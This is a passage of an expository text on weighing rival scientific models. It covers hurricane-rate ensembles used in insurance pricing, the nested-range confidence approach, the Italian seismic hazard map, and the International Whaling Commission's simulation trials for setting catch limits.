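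This is a particular concern at the longest return periods because ground-motion models usually describe the random scatter in shaking with a lognormal distribution, which has no upper limit. Strasser, Bommer and Abrahamson (2004), in *The Need for Upper Bounds on Seismic Ground Motion*, point out that this unlimited tail, rather than known physics, then controls the calculated hazard, and that some important studies have produced extremely high ground motions as a result. They propose cutting off the distribution at a limit based on the physical processes that produce the shaking. Experts would have to choose that limit largely from theory, since there are few if any records of shaking that strong.

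## Hurricane insurance: when a weighted average is not enough

An insurer that covers houses on the Atlantic coast of the United States needs to know how likely a hurricane is to hit each place. Few insurers employ enough scientists to work this out, so most buy the figures from specialist modelling firms. One of the largest, Risk Management Solutions (RMS), now part of Moody's, has offered a five-year forecast of hurricane landfalls, called the medium-term rate, since 2006. *North Atlantic Hurricane Version 21* (Waters, 2021) describes this rate as a weighted combination of thirteen models. RMS bases the weights on how well each model would have predicted the past, whereas earthquake engineers usually get the weights in their logic trees from experts.

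### Thirteen models

RMS does not publish its full set of models. In *Making confident decisions with model ensembles*, Roussos, Bradley and Frigg, philosophers who worked with scientists at a large insurer, pieced together the set's structure from RMS's papers and blog posts.

The set starts with two models. The direct model predicts landfalls from the number of past landfalls. The indirect model predicts how many storms will form in the Atlantic and multiplies that number by the share that usually reach the US coast. RMS also has a second version of each model that includes sea temperatures in the Indian and Pacific oceans, which affect the winds that can break up Atlantic storms.

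Hurricanes are common in some decades and scarce in others, and scientists disagree about why. In *shift* models, the Atlantic swings naturally between warm and cool phases that can last 20 to 40 years, and a switch in the next few years becomes more likely the longer it has been since the last one (RMS, 2015). In *active baseline* models, aerosols, fine particles in the air that cooled the sea, caused the quiet 1970s and 1980s. If this is right, there is no reason to expect another quiet phase, so these models forecast more landfalls. Although the two explanations are incompatible, RMS includes both by adding a shift version and an active baseline version of each of the four models, which brings the total to twelve.

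The thirteenth model is the long-term rate, which assumes hurricanes are equally frequent every year and estimates that frequency from the historical record. Some US states require insurers to use a historical rate when they file their prices.

### Weights from past forecasts

RMS sets the weights by testing each model on past periods. Roussos, Bradley and Frigg, in *Environmental Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, give the example of a model that must predict hurricane activity in 1970–75 using only earlier data. RMS compares the prediction with what happened, repeats the test for other periods, and turns the scores into weights. RMS told a trade publication in 2018 that the tests cover the past fifty years in five-year periods. The weights therefore respond to evidence in a way that a panel's opinions may not, but fifty years contain only ten separate five-year periods.

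These scores had a large effect on the forecast for 2017–2021. The Atlantic had few major hurricanes (Category 3 or above) between 2012 and 2015, and the shift models allowed for the possibility that a quiet phase had begun. The active baseline models and those driven by sea temperature did not, partly because the Atlantic was still warm. The shift models had the best scores, so they pulled the average down. RMS (2017) reported that the medium-term rate had fallen below the long-term rate for the first time, by 1 percent for all hurricanes and 6 percent for major ones. The average annual loss from US hurricanes was 16 percent lower than under the previous forecast. The headline rate was close to the long-term rate, so an insurer who looked only at that number would not have known that the models disagreed about whether a quiet phase had begun.

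Hurricanes Harvey, Irma and Maria followed within months. In *Impact of the 2017 North Atlantic Hurricane Season* (2018), RMS reran the forecast with several hypothetical 2018 seasons. If few major hurricanes formed and none reached the United States, the forecast would stay below the long-term rate. A single major US landfall would remove the quiet phase from the shift models and put the forecast slightly above that rate. In October 2018, Hurricane Michael hit Florida as a Category 5 storm. In *How Did the 2017-2018 Hurricanes Affect Medium-Term Rates?* (2019), Imbers Quintana reports a small rise in the next forecast for major hurricanes and warns that changes at the end of a record are very uncertain.

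RMS deserves credit for publishing these tests, but they suggest that the evidence does not constrain the forecast very well. AIR Worldwide's *The Near-Term Fallacy* calls the use of such forecasts scientifically unsound and says they make prices volatile. AIR sells competing models, so it has an interest in criticizing these forecasts, but its point about volatility fits this episode. Moody's RMS still presents the medium-term rate as its default view of how often hurricanes occur.

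### What the average leaves out

Roussos, Bradley and Frigg object mainly that averaging discards the spread of the models' results. They think an insurer with a lot at stake may reasonably charge more when the models disagree widely. This argument will not persuade someone who agrees with Der Kiureghian that aversion to an uncertain probability is illogical. The other objections should worry even such a person, because they concern whether the average is a good estimate.

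One problem is that there is too little data. The standard database has about 300 hurricanes that struck the US Atlantic coast, only a third of them major, and far fewer for any one region. The UK regulator requires insurers to arrange their business so that they would fail at most once in 200 years, but usable records cover at most 120 years. If a ruinous season comes once in 200 years on average, there is a 55 percent chance that a 120-year record does not contain one. Modellers fill the gaps with simulated storms, but they have to base the simulations on the same short record.

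The weights also depend on the scoring rule. Suppose three weather services put the chance of rain at 30, 50 and 80 percent, and it rains. The third did best, but it is not obvious how much more weight it should get. If we weight each service by the probability it gave to rain, and all three issue the same forecasts for the next day, the weighted average is 61 percent. If we weight them by the inverse of their squared errors, it is 73 percent. Roussos, Bradley and Frigg know of insurers and modelling firms that use different scoring rules with different results, although non-disclosure agreements prevent them from giving details. An insurer who buys an average to avoid choosing between hurricane scientists therefore still depends on someone's choice of scoring rule.

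They accept averaging when the uncertainty is known to be small, there are enough data to score the models properly, and different scoring rules give similar results. Short-range weather forecasts probably meet these conditions, since forecasters can check thousands of them a year.

### Pricing a contract with the confidence approach

Their alternative is the *confidence approach*, a theory of decision-making that Brian Hill proposed in 2013 and Bradley developed further. The decision-maker keeps several probability ranges, one inside another, instead of a single probability, and uses a wider range for a more important decision.

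Confidence here means how much good evidence supports a claim. We have more such evidence about the tested coin than about the stranger's coin. Roussos and colleagues point out that it would be incoherent to be more confident in a narrow range than in a wider one that contains it.

The philosophers' main example is an insurance contract that pays $100,000 if a hurricane strikes Fort Lauderdale, Florida, in 2021, and nothing otherwise. The insurer has no other business and must hold the full $100,000 in reserve. At a capital cost of 5 percent, this costs $5,000 a year. If $p$ is the probability of a strike, the lowest premium that avoids an expected loss is

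$$\$5{,}000+p\times\$100{,}000.$$

Ten made-up models give different values of $p$. The last column shows the range covered by each model together with those above it.

| Model | Skill weight | Probability of a strike | Range so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.7% | 0.70% | 0.70% |
| 2 | 20.7% | 0.71% | 0.70–0.71% |
| 3 | 15.8% | 0.68% | 0.68–0.71% |
| 4 | 11.6% | 0.74% | 0.68–0.74% |
| 5 | 11.5% | 0.76% | 0.68–0.76% |
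| 6 | 7.3% | 0.61% | 0.61–0.76% |
| 7 | 3.2% | 0.83% | 0.61–0.83% |
| 8 | 3.0% | 0.86% | 0.61–0.86% |
| 9 | 1.7% | 0.91% | 0.61–0.91% |
| 10 | 1.6% | 0.92% | 0.61–0.92% |

The insurer then proceeds as follows.

1. It builds the nested ranges. It starts with the best-scoring model, at 0.70 percent, and adds the others in order of score. The best five models give a range of 0.68 to 0.76 percent, and all ten give 0.61 to 0.92 percent.
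2. It assigns a confidence level to each range. At first it gives Low confidence to ranges from up to four models, Medium to those from five to seven, and High to those from eight or more. The modellers then object that model 8 was built for another region, and that its figure would set the upper end of the narrowest High range. The insurer therefore requires nine models for High confidence.
3. It rates the stakes of the decision from 0 to 1. The contract could bankrupt the company, but nobody's life depends on it, so the insurer chooses 0.75.
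4. It looks up how much confidence it needs at those stakes. Its policy, which the theory calls its *cautiousness*, is to require Low confidence for stakes below 0.6, Medium from 0.6 to 0.9, and High above that.
5. It takes the narrowest range with the required confidence, which is 0.68 to 0.76 percent, and applies a decision rule to it. The philosophers use the worst-case rule, so the insurer sets its price as if the probability were 0.76 percent.

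They compare the result with the weighted-average price and with the "safety" price of an underwriter who distrusts the average and doubles it. They also repeat the calculation for an insurer that spreads the same $100,000 of capital across twenty contracts.

| Method | Probability used | Price, one contract | Price each, twenty contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | 0.72% | $5,720 | $970 |
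| Average, doubled for safety | 1.44% | $6,440 | $1,690 |
| Confidence approach | 0.76% | $5,760 | $1,010 |

With one contract, the confidence price is 0.7 percent above the average price and 10.5 percent below the safety price. With twenty, it is 4.1 percent above and 40 percent below. (The twenty contracts would have to be for different places, since a single hurricane would trigger every contract in Fort Lauderdale.)

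The comparison with the safety price is a little unfair, because doubling the average gives a probability far above that of any model in the table. An underwriter who raised the average by 5.6 percent would get the same price as the confidence approach. But the confidence approach justifies the size of the increase and adjusts it to the stakes. If this were a minor contract for a large company, Low confidence would be enough and the price would be $5,700, slightly less than the average gives. If the stakes were above 0.9, the price would be $5,910.

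### How wide the range should be

In *Catastrophe insurance decision making when the science is uncertain*, Bradley (2024) asks what should determine the size of the set of probabilities. He notes that most theories of decision-making under ambiguity take the set as given, although the resulting decisions depend heavily on it. If an insurer includes every candidate model and prices for the worst, its policies may be too expensive to sell. If it keeps only models above some level of reliability, or within some distance of the best one, it risks introducing what he calls an "ad hoc filter".

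Bradley describes the choice as a compromise between specificity and robustness. "The probability of a flood is 0.25" is specific, and an insurer who trusts it can set a competitive price. "The probability is between 0.2 and 0.3" is less useful for setting a price, but a decision based on it will be sound across a wider range of possible probabilities. Scientists can say how much confidence the evidence supports in each statement, and the insurer has to decide how much confidence it needs.

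In the standard theory, an insurer chooses a tolerable probability of ruin, $\kappa$, and holds just enough capital that its losses will exceed it with at most that probability. Bradley adds a second number, $\gamma$, for the confidence that the insurer requires. If $\Pi_\gamma$ is the smallest set of probability distributions that gives this confidence, the capital requirement becomes

$$Z=\min\{x : P(\text{loss}>x)\le\kappa \text{ for every } P \text{ in } \Pi_\gamma\}.$$

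The insurer prices a new contract the same way, by calculating the price under each distribution in the set and charging the highest.

Better science can therefore make insurance cheaper even if the best estimate stays the same. Bradley imagines an insurer that can sell hurricane cover in Florida or earthquake cover in Pakistan. The best estimates of the losses are identical, but the evidence for the hurricane estimate is stronger. The insurer needs a wider set of distributions to be equally confident about the earthquakes, so it should charge more for that cover. If it already has a lot of hurricane business, it must weigh the weaker evidence about earthquakes against the benefit of diversifying.

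A company that cares less about model uncertainty can also take over some of the risk. In Bradley's example, an insurer with a $\kappa$ of 0.2 percent considers three models of its losses and needs about $10 million in capital. A reinsurer (a company that insures insurers) uses only one of the three and would need $8 million. To reduce the chance of ruin from 5 percent to 0.2 percent, the insurer must set aside another $7 million, while the reinsurer needs only $5 million. At a capital cost of 5 percent, the difference is worth $100,000 a year, which the two companies can share. But the reinsurer saves this money by ignoring two of the models. If the most pessimistic one is right, the reinsurer's chance of ruin is above 0.2 percent, and the insurer's cover may fail when it is most needed.

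Bradley argues that $\gamma$ should usually rise with the stakes, but leaves its level to the insurer. He cites growing evidence that insurers charge more when probabilities are uncertain, but little evidence that they have an explicit procedure for doing so.

### The Italian seismic hazard map

Zanetti applies the confidence approach to MPS19, a seismic hazard map that the Italian government commissioned in 2015. The map uses eleven models of how often earthquakes occur across Italy. The mapmakers weighted each model by multiplying its score from tests against data by its score from a panel of experts, then rescaled the weights to sum to one.

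Zanetti takes one quantity from the map, the number of magnitude 4.5 earthquakes in Italy per year. The models' estimates range from about 3 to 17. The weighted mean is about 5.7, and the mapmakers express the uncertainty as a probability distribution over roughly 4 to 8.

For the confidence approach, Zanetti starts with the two models the panel scored highest. Their scores are almost equal, at 0.224 and 0.219, but one gives about 6.1 earthquakes a year and the other about 4.75. He therefore draws a separate series of nested ranges around each figure. On this account, the panel believes the true rate is close to either 4.75 or 6.1, and does not believe it is a value in between, such as 5.4.

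The results differ because averaging turns the panel's support for two separate estimates into support for a figure between them. The nested ranges keep the estimates separate and use only the panel's roughly equal trust in the two models. To build a weighted tree, experts assess the models and their components, and the calculation produces the final figure. Under Zanetti's proposal, they instead assess the final figure directly, so an expert who finds a model plausible overall can still reject its estimate for magnitude 4.5.

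Zanetti's labels are confusing because he gives "high confidence" to the narrow ranges around the two figures, whereas in Hill's theory the narrowest ranges have the lowest confidence. An engineer who followed Hill would use the narrow ranges only for minor decisions and would need much wider ones for a nuclear plant.

Zanetti also does not work out a decision. If more earthquakes are always worse, a planner who applied the worst-case rule to the two central figures would use 6.1, about 7 percent above the weighted mean. She would also use 6.1 if the set included every value between 4.75 and 6.1, because the rule uses only the worst value. Keeping the two estimates apart therefore describes the disagreement better but would not change this decision.

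### Weighting in another form?

One objection is that the confidence approach still weights the models implicitly, because someone has to decide which models are best and how many of them are needed for Medium or High confidence.

Roussos, Bradley and Frigg reply that they use only the *order* of the models. The two scoring rules for the weather services gave averages of 61 and 73 percent, but both ranked the services in the same order. An insurer who needs only the order can therefore ignore the disagreement between the rules. Experts can also often say that one model is better than another without knowing how much better. If the experts choose the wrong model as the centre, the wider ranges for important decisions provide some protection.

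This answers only part of the objection, because different scores can also produce different rankings. When Zanetti ranks the Italian models by their test results instead of the panel's scores, the top two give about 6.2 and 7 earthquakes a year, and the estimate of 4.75 drops to the next level.

The boundaries between confidence levels also affect the price. If Medium confidence required four models instead of five, the Fort Lauderdale price would be $5,740, and if it required seven, it would be $5,830. Ignoring the skill scores and weighting all ten models equally would change the average price from $5,720 to about $5,770. In this example, the choice of boundary matters at least as much as the choice of weights. Counting models also has the same problem with near copies as a logic tree. If somebody added a copy of model 1, the best five models would no longer include model 5, and the price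 would fall to $5,740 without any new evidence. The philosophers suggest that an insurer could look at the evidence behind each model instead of counting models, which would help but require more judgment.

In the example of the power plant with three models, a yes-or-no decision can depend on the chosen confidence level. Suppose the regulator uses model A alone for Low confidence, A and B for Medium, and all three for High. Full operation meets the limit of one in ten thousand at Low and Medium confidence and exceeds it tenfold at High. The regulator now has to defend the confidence level at which model C is included instead of a weight of 0.1 for that model.

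A better argument for the approach may be that it shows who is responsible for each judgment. Roussos and colleagues suggest that an insurer's scientists should supply the ranges and their confidence levels, senior managers should decide how to measure the stakes, and the shareholders' appetite for uncertainty should determine how cautious to be. At present, an underwriter who distrusts the average may adjust it on their own. Dividing the work makes it easier to notice when two people have added a margin for the same doubt.

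The approach still needs models that are good enough to support the required confidence. For hurricanes, the philosophers doubt that the scores can put the models in a reliable order. They would then start from the best model, if there is one, and add the others in order of how close their estimates are to its estimate. This happens to give the same order in the Fort Lauderdale example, but a poor model's estimate can also be close to the best model's. If there is no best model and no defensible statistical method, the insurer can use only the full range of the models' results, which deserves only Low confidence. An insurer who needs High confidence must then use a wider range than the models give, and has little guidance on how much wider. At the extreme, the range runs from 0 to 100 percent, and the lowest acceptable premium for the Fort Lauderdale contract is $105,000, which is more than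 the contract could ever pay out.

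## Whaling quotas: testing a rule against ranked hypotheses

The scientists who advise the International Whaling Commission (IWC) write down a rule for setting catch limits, simulate it under many hypotheses about the whales, and keep it only if the whales do well enough. They don't have to agree on which hypothesis is right, as long as the rule works under all the serious ones. Earthquake engineers and insurers work in the opposite order, using rival models to estimate a danger and then deciding what to do about it.

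This approach replaced an earlier one that had failed. IWC's *The 'moratorium'* explains that scientific uncertainty had made it hard to agree on catch limits under the previous procedure. This difficulty and differing attitudes to whaling itself were among the reasons the Commission voted in 1982 to suspend commercial whaling. The Commission's Scientific Committee then developed the Revised Management Procedure, which aims for steady catch limits, a low risk of depleting any stock (a group of whales that breed together), and the highest catch compatible with both. In IWC's *Resolution 1994-5* (1994), the Commission accepted the procedure's specification and ruled that nobody should modify it without express instructions.

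The core of the procedure is a formula called the catch limit algorithm. Its only inputs are past catches and abundance estimates from sighting surveys, and it allows no catch if the stock seems to be below 54 percent of its unexploited size. Since the formula is the same everywhere, the main choice in each region is how to divide the ocean. The committee compares several *variants*, which differ in the areas that get their own catch limits and in where whalers take the catch.

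### Why the boundaries matter

Suppose 2,000 whales live near a coast and 8,000 live farther out. A simple rule allows whalers to catch 1 percent of the total each year, and they take all of it near the coast. If the whales are a single stock that mixes freely and can grow by 2 percent a year, a catch of 100 does no harm.

If the coastal whales are a separate stock, the same catch removes 5 percent of them in the first year. Even if the coastal stock grows by 2 percent a year and the offshore stock stays at 8,000, the coastal stock dies out in year 29. By then the rule has lowered the annual catch only from 100 to 80, because the total has fallen only from 10,000 to 8,000. Separate limits for the two areas would prevent this, but whalers could then take only 20 whales near the coast in the first year.

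Disputes about whaling quotas are therefore often about stock structure. The other important unknown is productivity, which the committee measures by the *maximum sustainable yield rate*, the largest share of a stock that whalers could take every year indefinitely. The committee usually runs trials with rates of 1 and 4 percent.

### A simulated century

A *trial* simulates one combination of hypotheses. The IWC's *The AWMP/RMP Implementation Simulation Trials for the North Atlantic Minke Whales* (2021) describes how a typical trial works.

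1. Analysts first fit the simulated population to the past. They generate 100 versions of the historical data, each with different random errors, and estimate the original stock sizes and the whales' movements from each version.
2. The program tracks the whales by stock, age and sex. Each year it removes the catch and the natural deaths and adds the calves. The average number of calves per mature female is

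$$B\left[1+A\left(1-\left(\frac{N}{K}\right)^{z}\right)\right],$$

where $N$ is the number of whales aged one or over and $K$ is that number before whaling. An unexploited stock has $B$ calves per female, and a depleted one has more. Analysts choose $A$ and $z$ to match the productivity they want to test.

3. The program simulates sighting surveys, with errors. If the true number of whales in the survey area is $P$ and the number before whaling was $P^*$, the typical error as a share of the true number is

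$$\sqrt{\tau\left(0.12+0.025\,\frac{P^*}{P}\right)},$$

where analysts set $\tau$ from the precision of earlier surveys. With $\tau$ at 1, the error is 38 percent for an unexploited population and 50 percent for one that has shrunk to a fifth of its original size.

4. The catch rule calculates a limit for each area from the past catches and the survey estimates, which arrive two years late. It has no access to the true number of whales or the true number of stocks.
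5. The program removes the catch from whichever stocks are in the area, in proportion to their density, and goes on to the next year.

In the committee's standard tests, analysts run a 100-year simulation 100 times. A mistake in the catch limit can be corrected if later surveys reveal it in time. For example, if the stock is less productive than expected, the estimates fall and so does the catch limit. In the coastal example this feedback does not help, because the surveys combine the two stocks.

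### Plausibility ranks and pass marks

The committee ranks hypotheses as high, medium or low in plausibility instead of giving them numerical weights. It discards low-plausibility trials and applies a more lenient standard to medium-plausibility trials than to high-plausibility ones (Rademeyer, Plagányi and Butterworth, 2007, *Tips and tricks in designing management procedures*).

A trial combines several hypotheses, so it needs its own plausibility rank. Of the 2019 trials for Bryde's whales in the western North Pacific, those that assumed a productivity of 1 percent ranked medium and ones that assumed 4 percent ranked high, under either of two stock hypotheses. This is consistent with ranking each trial by its least plausible assumption.

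The IWC's *Report of the Sub-Committee on Implementation Reviews and Simulation Trials* (2020) gives the scoring rules from the committee's guidelines. Analysts calculate two statistics for each stock in a trial. The *final depletion* is the size of the stock after 100 years as a share of the number its environment can support, so despite its name a higher value is better. The *minimum depletion ratio* is the lowest value, over the same 100 years, of the stock's size divided by the size it would have been if people had killed whales only by accident, for instance in fishing nets. For both statistics the committee uses the 5th percentile of the simulations, which with 100 runs is roughly the fifth-worst result.

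To get a pass mark, analysts simulate an equivalent single stock. It has the same range of starting sizes and faces the same changes in its environment, but there is no doubt about its boundaries. They manage it with two settings of the catch limit algorithm, 0.72 and 0.60. These numbers are the shares of its unexploited size at which a stock typically ends up in a standard test, so 0.72 is the more cautious. The variant's performance is then:

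- *acceptable* if the 5th percentile of either statistic is above its value for the single stock at the 0.72 setting, or if the 5th percentile of the minimum depletion ratio is above 0.999;
- *borderline* if it is not acceptable but the 5th percentile of either statistic is above its value at the 0.60 setting;
- *unacceptable* if both are below their values at the 0.60 setting.

Suppose the 5th percentile of final depletion for the single stock is 0.45 at the 0.60 setting and 0.55 at the 0.72 setting. A variant that scores 0.50 is borderline, unless its minimum depletion ratio makes it acceptable.

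The pass mark depends on the difficulty of the trial. If a trial assumes that the ocean will support only half as many whales in a hundred years, the single stock used to set the pass mark faces the same decline. This is fair because the rule cannot prevent the decline, but it means a variant can pass even when a stock ends the century in poor condition. The criterion measures only the harm from not knowing the stock structure, which is one part of the risk to the whales.

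The final verdict on a variant depends on the trials' ranks. A variant that is acceptable in every trial is "acceptable without research". It can still get this verdict if it is borderline, but close to acceptable, in a small number of medium-ranked trials. An unacceptable score in a high-ranked trial rules the variant out. A variant that falls between these cases may be "acceptable with research", so whalers could use it for a limited period while scientists investigate the hypotheses under which it does badly.

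The committee's procedure is closer to the worst-case rule than to a weighted mean. The committee never calculates an overall probability that a stock will collapse, and a good result in one trial cannot make up for a failure in another. But the procedure is less strict than the worst-case rule, because a hypothesis ranked as less plausible has a lower pass mark.

### Bryde's whales: everything passes

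The 2019 trials show how much judgment remains after the scoring. The committee considered two hypotheses about Bryde's whales, both of which assumed two stocks. In one, the stocks live in separate areas, and in the other they mix in the middle. Combining these with two productivity values, different catch histories and other assumptions gave 20 trials, half ranked medium and half high.

Five variants were compared under two plans for future surveys, one annual and the other every two years. All performed satisfactorily in the high trials, so the decision depended on the ten medium trials. No variant was unacceptable in any of those.

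| Variant | Surveys | Acceptable | Borderline | Median annual catch | Of which nearest Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | every two years | 9 | 1 | 130 | 45 |
| 1 | every year | 10 | 0 | 136 | 49 |
| 2 | every two years | 9 | 1 | 138 | 111 |
| 2 | every year | 4 | 6 | 151 | 127 |
| 3 | every two years | 9 | 1 | 138 | 62 |
| 3 | every year | 8 | 2 | 151 | 72 |
| 4 | every two years | 5 | 5 | 143 | 45 |
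| 4 | every year | 5 | 5 | 148 | 48 |
| 5 | every two years | 9 | 1 | 155 | 69 |
| 5 | every year | 4 | 6 | 165 | 76 |

Variant 1 sets a separate limit in each of three areas. Variant 2 merges the two western areas and takes their whole catch from the one nearest Japan, as in the coastal example. This more than doubles the catch there, and with yearly surveys Variant 2 is borderline in six trials out of ten.

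The sub-committee found each borderline result only marginally different from acceptable, and declared all five variants acceptable without research under both survey plans. It named variants 2 and 5 as the best for catches. Six out of ten trials is hard to call a small number, so the sub-committee seems to have given more weight to how near the misses were than to how many there were. That may be reasonable, because with 100 simulations a 5th percentile depends on a handful of runs, and a marginal miss could be partly chance. But an outsider could not have predicted the verdict from the guidelines alone.

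The better information from yearly surveys benefited whalers more than whales. It raised the median catch for every variant, but also produced more borderline scores for variants 2, 3 and 5.

### Minke whales: what to do without agreement

Common minke whales in the western North Pacific caused the committee far more trouble. Everyone accepts there are at least two stocks, J west of Japan and O to the east, which overlap in places. They disagree about whether there are more.

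The first round of trials began in 1993 and ended in 2003. Pastene and Hatanaka describe its four hypotheses in *A brief background of the RMP Implementations*. Hypothesis B had only the J and O stocks, and A added an occasional third stock, W, far offshore. C split the O stock into a western and an eastern one, with fixed boundaries between these and W. D had the J, O and W stocks, with O and W mixing gradually. The committee could not agree on how plausible the hypotheses were, and eventually ranked all four high.

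All six variants were acceptable under A and B. When C and D were also ranked high, only variants 1 and 5 were. Variant 6, which had the best catches under A and B, treated a large area as a single unit and took its catch from two parts of it. Variant 5 divided its catch among smaller areas. The table gives the median number of whales killed each year, including accidental catches, in two trials with a productivity of 4 percent.

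| | Variant 6, hypothesis A | Variant 5, hypothesis C |
|---|---|---|
| O whales | 132 | 57 |
| W whales | 21 | 94 |
| Total | 153 | 151 |

The totals are almost the same, but the hypotheses also differ, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the variant. The location of the catch changed, with most of it offshore under variant 5, beyond the reach of Japan's small coastal whaling boats. Most committee members recommended variant 5, while others preferred variant 6.

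The guidelines that the committee adopted the following year have a different default. If members cannot agree on the rank of a hypothesis, they treat it as medium. IWC's *Report of the First Intersessional Workshop on the Implementation Review* (2020) describes the committee's next review of the minke whales, in 2013. The committee now had three hypotheses, again labelled A, B and C. Hypothesis A had a J stock and an O stock. Hypothesis B added a separate stock in the Yellow Sea. Hypothesis C had five stocks, three of them to the east of Japan. The members disagreed again, so all three hypotheses were ranked medium.

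| Verdict in 2013 | Variants |
|---|---|
| Acceptable without research | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8 |
| Candidates for acceptable with research | 5, 7, 9, 11 |
| Unacceptable | 10 |

Some members noted that all but two of the unacceptable trials were under hypothesis C. The rank of C therefore decided much of the outcome. If C had been ranked low, the committee would have discarded the trials under C, which included nearly all the failures. If C had been ranked high, any variant that failed one of those trials would have been rejected, with no option of further research. The medium rank kept four variants available on condition that scientists studied the question.

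Six of eleven variants passed outright in 2013, compared with two of six in 2003. The variants and hypotheses were different, so these counts don't prove that a default of medium is more permissive than a default of high. The new default also lowered the rank of A and B. If a trial is only as plausible as its weakest assumption, the 2013 review had no trials of high plausibility, even for the two-stock hypothesis that many members considered well supported.

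Later evidence contradicted part of hypothesis C. In 2018 the committee agreed that data on closely related whales had ruled out separate, non-overlapping stocks east of Japan. Finding a parent on one side of a supposed boundary and its offspring on the other is evidence against that boundary. But the question was still open at the 2019 workshop. One new genetic analysis suggested that up to two populations besides J and O might live in Japan's coastal waters. In another, the pattern did not match the stocks C had proposed. If the committee had discarded C in 2013, it would have correctly rejected the fixed boundaries, but it might have lost a warning about coastal stocks that scientists still take seriously.

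### Management strategy evaluation

The general name for this approach is *management strategy evaluation*. Punt and colleagues (2014) trace the IWC's use of it to the late 1980s. South African fisheries scientists were also early users, and it spread after an international symposium in 1998. *Developing management procedures that are robust to uncertainty* (Punt and Donovan, 2007) contrasts the approach with traditional fisheries advice, which relied on a single best assessment of the stock.

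Kell, Mosqueira and colleagues (2007), in *FLR*, divide the simulation into a "true" system and an observed one. The true system, or *operating model*, contains the animals, the environment and the people who hunt or fish. The observed system contains the data, the assessment and the rule. The rule's decisions act on the true system, but not necessarily as managers intended. For example, fishers may misreport their catches to get around a quota, and the false reports become data for setting the next quota. A rule that works perfectly in a simulation without misreporting may fail once the operating model includes it.

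The operating model should be as realistic as the evidence allows, but the rule can be simple. Rademeyer and colleagues cite tests on South African hake in which a rule based on a simple population model outperformed one based on a more realistic model. The realistic model fitted random noise in the data, which made catch limits vary more from year to year with no benefit.

The paper recommends sorting operating models into two groups. The *reference set* contains highly plausible models that make a big difference to the results, and analysts use it to adjust the rule. The *robustness tests* cover a wider range of less plausible or less important possibilities, such as biased surveys or missing future data, and analysts use them to look for failures in the rule. For South African hake, the reference set had 24 models, which combined two assumptions about natural deaths, three about the species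 in old catches and four about reproduction. The analysts also had 28 robustness tests and dropped those that gave much the same results as the reference set, but the paper recommends checking the final rule against the full list of tests.

ICCAT, the commission that manages Atlantic tuna, used the same division for skipjack in the western Atlantic. Its reference set has nine models, weighted equally because its scientists considered them equally plausible. Another 18 models test what happens if boats exceed their quota by 10 or 20 percent. Equal weights are another possible default when nobody can justify a ranking, although the weight each possibility gets then depends on how finely analysts divide the possibilities, as in a logic tree.

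Doug Butterworth, a mathematician who worked on both whales and hake, described the IWC's ranks as a way to take formal account of robustness trials. In *The approach recently developed by the IWC Scientific Committee* (2007), he says that the point of testing procedures is to cover every plausible explanation of the data as well as the best one. In his paper with Rademeyer and Plagányi, he accepts that numerical weights would in principle be better, because analysts could use them to combine all the trials into one score and rank the rules. But formal statistical methods can rarely supply these weights. A practical substitute is for committee members to write down their own weights independently and then try to reach a consensus.

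The three authors also warn that a combined score can hide a bad result. Suppose a rule leaves a stock at 70 percent of its unexploited size in nine equally weighted trials and at 10 percent in the tenth. Its average is 64 percent, while a second rule leaves the stock at 62 percent in all ten. Managers might well prefer the second rule, but only if they see the result of the tenth trial. The authors therefore want analysts to report any scenario in which a rule does much worse, whatever the scenario's weight.

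The same kind of test is useful outside fisheries. ASCOBANS (2026), a European agreement that protects porpoises and small dolphins, simulated annual limits on the number of animals people kill, mostly by accident in fishing nets. The limits were 1.7, 1.0, 0.7 and 0.2 percent of the population. The simulated populations would be stable, growing, shrinking or fluctuating without these deaths, and their maximum growth rates were 2, 4 and 8 percent a year. Since nobody knows how many porpoises the sea can support, the simulations compared each population with the same one without the deaths, much as the whaling committee's minimum depletion ratio does.

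### Ranking as negotiation

Pastene and Hatanaka complain that the whaling committee has no objective way to rank hypotheses. In 2002 Japanese scientists scored the four minke hypotheses with the Akaike information criterion, which favours models that fit the data well with few parameters, and found C and D implausible. The committee could not agree that the statistic was valid for this purpose, so it kept all four. According to Pastene and Hatanaka, the committee refused to discuss several more papers on plausibility in 2003 and ranked every hypothesis high in order to finish. They call the resulting trials "useless for the objective of management".

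Both worked at the Institute of Cetacean Research, which ran Japan's scientific whaling, and the hypotheses they favoured allowed more coastal whaling. The committee also had some reason for its doubts, since the test used only one type of DNA. But it is a fair complaint that the committee rejected one method of ranking without having another, and that some hypotheses then ranked high because the meeting had to end.

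Supporters of the five-stock hypothesis had evidence too. In *Stock structure of western North Pacific minke whales*, Baker, Slikas and colleagues (2011) examined the hypothesis by comparing the DNA of whales caught accidentally off Korea and Japan and whales caught in Japan's scientific whaling. Pastene and Hatanaka object that supporters of the hypothesis had pooled J and O whales in their samples. Samples containing different mixtures of two stocks can look like extra stocks. The argument was at least partly about how to interpret the data, so a better scoring formula would not have settled it.

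The default of medium lets the committee finish without settling such arguments, and it limits what either side can gain by being stubborn. A majority cannot dismiss an awkward hypothesis by ranking it low if a determined minority disagrees. But the same default lets a minority lower a well-supported hypothesis from high to medium by refusing to agree, which lowers the pass mark. Members who know which variants fail under which hypothesis have an incentive to do this. Fixing the ranks before anyone has seen the results would partly remedy the problem, though an experienced member can probably guess the results.

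Discarding low-ranked trials is harder to defend. In a logic tree, even a branch with a small weight counts towards the mean, but a hypothesis that the committee ranks low contributes nothing, however bad its consequences. If the committee ranked the two-stock hypothesis low in the coastal example, the combined limit would pass every remaining trial. Rademeyer and colleagues' robustness tests offer some protection, because they include less plausible scenarios without letting them control the choice of rule.

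The committee can legitimately drop a hypothesis. Early in each review, it excludes those that contradict the data, and it dropped two of the four hypotheses about North Atlantic minke whales after new genetic results. It also tries to avoid detailed work on hypotheses that would lead to similar management. Hypotheses that the data neither support nor exclude are more difficult. For these, the "with research" verdict is probably the scheme's best feature, because it gives people who want a higher catch a reason to pay for research that might show the hypothesis is wrong.

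Some fisheries scientists would involve more people in the choice. In *Specifying and weighting scenarios for MSE robustness trials*, Levontin, Leach and colleagues (2015) looked for a way to ask Atlantic bluefin tuna stakeholders which uncertainties to include and how much each might matter. Stakeholders can suggest possibilities the modellers missed. But their stake in the quota means they are not neutral judges of plausibility, so their answers are more useful for adding scenarios than for removing them.

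Rankings are meant to be revisited. *Some lessons from implementing management procedures* compares a procedure to an autopilot that could in theory run indefinitely, but recommends reviews as research resolves some of the original uncertainties. The whaling committee normally reviews its trials about every five years, while American duck managers revise their weights every year.

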